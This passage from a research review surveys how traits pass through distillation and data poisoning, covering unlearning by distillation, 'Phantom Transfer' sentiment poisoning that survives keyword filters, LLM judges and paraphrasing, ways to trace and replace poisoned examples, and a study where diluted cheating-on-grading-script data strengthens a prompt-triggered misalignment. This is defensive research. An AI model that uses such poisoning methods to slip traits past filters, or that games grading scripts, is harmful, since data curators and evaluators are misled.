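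The students relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen it. Students relearned more slowly when their teachers had unlearned better. The best arithmetic teacher scored 80 percent on the problems it was meant to keep solving and 1.3 percent on those it was meant to unlearn. Another teacher scored 62 and 6.8 percent, and its student relearned faster.

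A second experiment used a teacher that had never seen Korean. Two students learned to match its outputs almost perfectly, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights of a model that knew Korean. The second student relearned Korean far faster than the first learned it, so matching the teacher's outputs had not erased the ability from its weights.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student then starts from

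(1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + α · β · (random weights)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40 percent of each weight and gets noise at 6 percent of the usual starting scale. A larger α slowed relearning, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. This took 60 to 80 percent as much computing power as retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01 percent of the pre-training data. They stopped distilling once the student reached 95 percent of its teacher's performance on the ability to be kept, or after one pass through the data.

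The side effects were larger when Lee and colleagues removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. Relearning became slower, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 4.88 percent lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too briefly, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pre-training.

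### Why a suppressed ability stays behind while hidden traits pass

A student learns from its teacher's outputs, so it may not inherit something those outputs don't express. This is compatible with subliminal learning, where a trait can change the outputs in ways a reader can't see, as when the owl prompt changed some of the digits. Lee's teachers, by contrast, were trained until their outputs on Korean text contained as little Korean as possible.

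Lee's new students also started from random weights, so they lacked the shared starting weights that let number lists pass on a preference for owls. Harm avoidance passed between model families without shared starting weights, probably because it changed the wording of ordinary science answers. The triggered refusals are an intermediate case, since only the teachers' full probabilities contained enough trace of them for students to learn them.

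So a new student is most likely to be free of a trait if it starts from random weights and the trait doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities for any training prompt. Few commercial students start from random weights. A student that starts from the same base model as its teacher may already have the trait, as the student that started with Korean did. Lee and colleagues tested only abilities, so it is still unknown whether a student would also fail to inherit a disposition that its teacher hides.

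### A sentiment that survived filtering

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out a trait that they had planted. They told a teacher, usually Gemma 3 12B, to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary requests as briefly as possible. They used about 100 search patterns for each target to remove answers that referred to it. Then a language model that knew about the attack rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any answer with a rating above zero. A typical answer that passed both filters describes an API as "A software intermediary."

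Students from several model families still acquired the sentiment. They were asked for their favourite president, religion and so on. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan in 74 percent of answers and Qwen3-14B did so in 96 percent. Students of a control teacher almost never named the target of the sentiment.

The researchers then applied further defences to the filtered data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target, in percent. The first column is a control in which they removed a tenth of the answers at random.

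| Target | Random removal | Filtered again by an informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |

The judge flagged only 1.4 to 5.8 percent of the answers for removal. Paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan by more than two thirds, a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. In the larger GPT-4.1, paraphrasing lowered all four figures by 6 to 25 points. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance.

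They also trained a classifier on examples of the poisoned answers, which no real defender would have. Filtering with this classifier eliminated mentions of Stalin but left the other three targets at 34 to 56 percent.

### Did the filters miss related content?

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* was the researchers' first description of the attack, and readers objected that its data still contained related content. For example, the pro-Catholic teacher answered "A thorny crown" when asked for a metaphor for how homework can make a student feel, and the pro-British teacher compared winter to a grey tweed cloak. One commenter preferred to call the effect "subtle generalization" and predicted that a capable model could often guess the target from the data.

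Another reader tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand answers from each dataset, without the examples the post had singled out. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York (a fifth target) and guessed Russia for the Stalin data. It missed Catholicism and Reagan.

In a follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the researchers replied that the sentiment survives both stricter filtering and paraphrasing, so it can't be only in the obvious examples or only in the exact wording. This is a good answer to the claim that a few careless examples explain everything, but it doesn't rule out a slant in thousands of answers that is too slight in each one for a judge to flag.

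Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found such a slant. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, subtracted the vector of a clean model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences over the dataset. From a list of candidate topics, they then took the 20 terms closest to that average. When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the 20 terms included one related to the true target for 97 percent of datasets, and one related to a given wrong target 7 percent of the time. When the clean answers came from other models, the figures were 57 and 11 percent.

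The method detects the topic but can't tell whether the sentiment toward it is love or hatred. It also doesn't prove that the slant causes the transfer. But different models learn similar associations between words and topics, so a slant in meaning would explain why the sentiment passes between model families while animal preferences in number lists mostly don't. I would therefore count Phantom Transfer as a case where the trait is hidden from someone reading single answers but visible in the whole collection.

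The meaning of the text can't explain every trait that survives rewriting. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from faithful paraphrases written by a copy of the same model that had a favourite animal. When that animal was the dolphin, the students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points if the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points if it contradicted the preference.

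### Finding and replacing the responsible examples

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the Phantom Transfer data to compare ways of tracing a trait to its source. The data suit this because each biased answer has a clean counterpart. One of the paper's methods, GradDiff, identifies the planted trait without a description of what to look for.

The only figures available for the comparison come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model, so they need checking against the original. It reports that the student named the target in 63 percent of answers before any repair. The researchers then replaced 1 percent of the biased answers with clean ones, choosing them in different ways:

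| How they chose the answers to replace | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| SwapMagic, a new method | 31% |
| MAGIC, which estimates each example's influence on the student | 37% |
| A language model's judgement | 54% |
| At random | 61% |

If these figures are right, a small part of the data had a large influence, even though the slant is spread over all of it. Barlark also reports that replacing answers generally worked better than dropping them, as in the Gemini experiments. Replacing answers requires a clean answer for each suspect one, and calculating every example's influence takes a lot of computation.

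Adding clean answers often helps too, even when the biased ones haven't been identified. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the sentiment depended on the share of biased answers, not their number. Mixing 2,000 biased answers with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) confirmed that dilution weakens the sentiment, and found that training all of the student's weights passed on less of it than training with LoRA.

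Diluting bad examples with clean ones can strengthen the trait if the bad examples share a recognisable signal. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. It gave misaligned answers about 7 percent of the time, much as it did before this training. When they diluted these examples to a fifth of the data with clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16 percent. They argue that the contrast teaches the model to link the bad behaviour to the prompt. The rate under a normal prompt didn't change, so a test without the grading-script prompt would miss the problem.

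### Repairing the finished student

Someone who downloads a distilled model usually can't change its teacher or its training data. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, adjust the student's weights directly, using pairs of good and bad answers and some general text in place of the original data. The change to the weights is

−β · (G + λI)⁻¹ · g

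Here g is the gradient of a loss that falls as the student learns to prefer the good answers, and β sets the size of the step. The matrix G measures how strongly each direction in the weights affects the student's predictions on the general text, and λ is a small constant that keeps the step from becoming too large. Suppose two directions would improve the answers equally, but G is 9 along one and 0 along the other. With λ = 1, the step is ten times as long along the second, which hardly affects general text. The method therefore could not remove the trait and keep the ability if both lay along the same direction, as the task and the quirk do in the linear illustration.

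Shubham and colleagues repaired three GPT-2 students and three Qwen students, with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The students' scores improved by 5.3 to 8.6 percent on ethical judgement and by 1.6 to 6.1 percent on truthfulness. The researchers measured ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose by at most 1.56 percent in the GPT-2 students and 0.35 percent in the Qwen students, and sometimes fell. According to the abstract, ability declined by less than 1 percent, but perplexity rose by more than that in three of the twelve GPT-2 results.

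The gains are small. The measures are log odds, and the largest improvements, of about 0.3, cut the odds of a bad answer by roughly a quarter. Shubham and colleagues compare the repaired students with the unrepaired ones but give no scores for the teachers, so we can't tell whether the repair restored something lost in distillation, removed a fault inherited from the teacher, or added a quality that neither model had. Perplexity is also a narrow test of ability.

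### The methods compared

The table also includes results from the two previous sections. "Unclear" marks results with no direct measure of ability. That gap is the main obstacle to using them as evidence that a trait can be separated from ability.

| Method | Did the trait fall? | Did ability hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Distil an unlearned teacher into a new or damaged student | Yes, and the ability was slow to return | Mostly in small models; 4.88% lower on MMLU for Gemma-2-2B |
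| Keep only correct answers | No, harm acceptance still passed | Yes, science scores rose |
| Filter out related answers (Phantom Transfer) | Little or not at all | Unclear |
| Paraphrase answers (Phantom Transfer) | Partly, with one increase | Unclear |
| Rewrite science answers | No, the difference between students remained | Unclear |
| Exclude divergence tokens | Partly, by 28% and 64% in two students | Yes, no significant loss |
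| Mix in the original teacher's answers | Yes, at half to three quarters of the data | Unclear |
| Drop related prompts (Gemini and Nemotron) | Hardly | Unclear |
| Replace the answers to related prompts | Yes in Gemini, partly in Nemotron | Unclear |
| Preference training afterwards | Yes, but a difference between students remained | Unclear; one student became much more cautious |
| Adjust the finished student's weights | Slightly | Nearly, with perplexity up by at most 1.56% |
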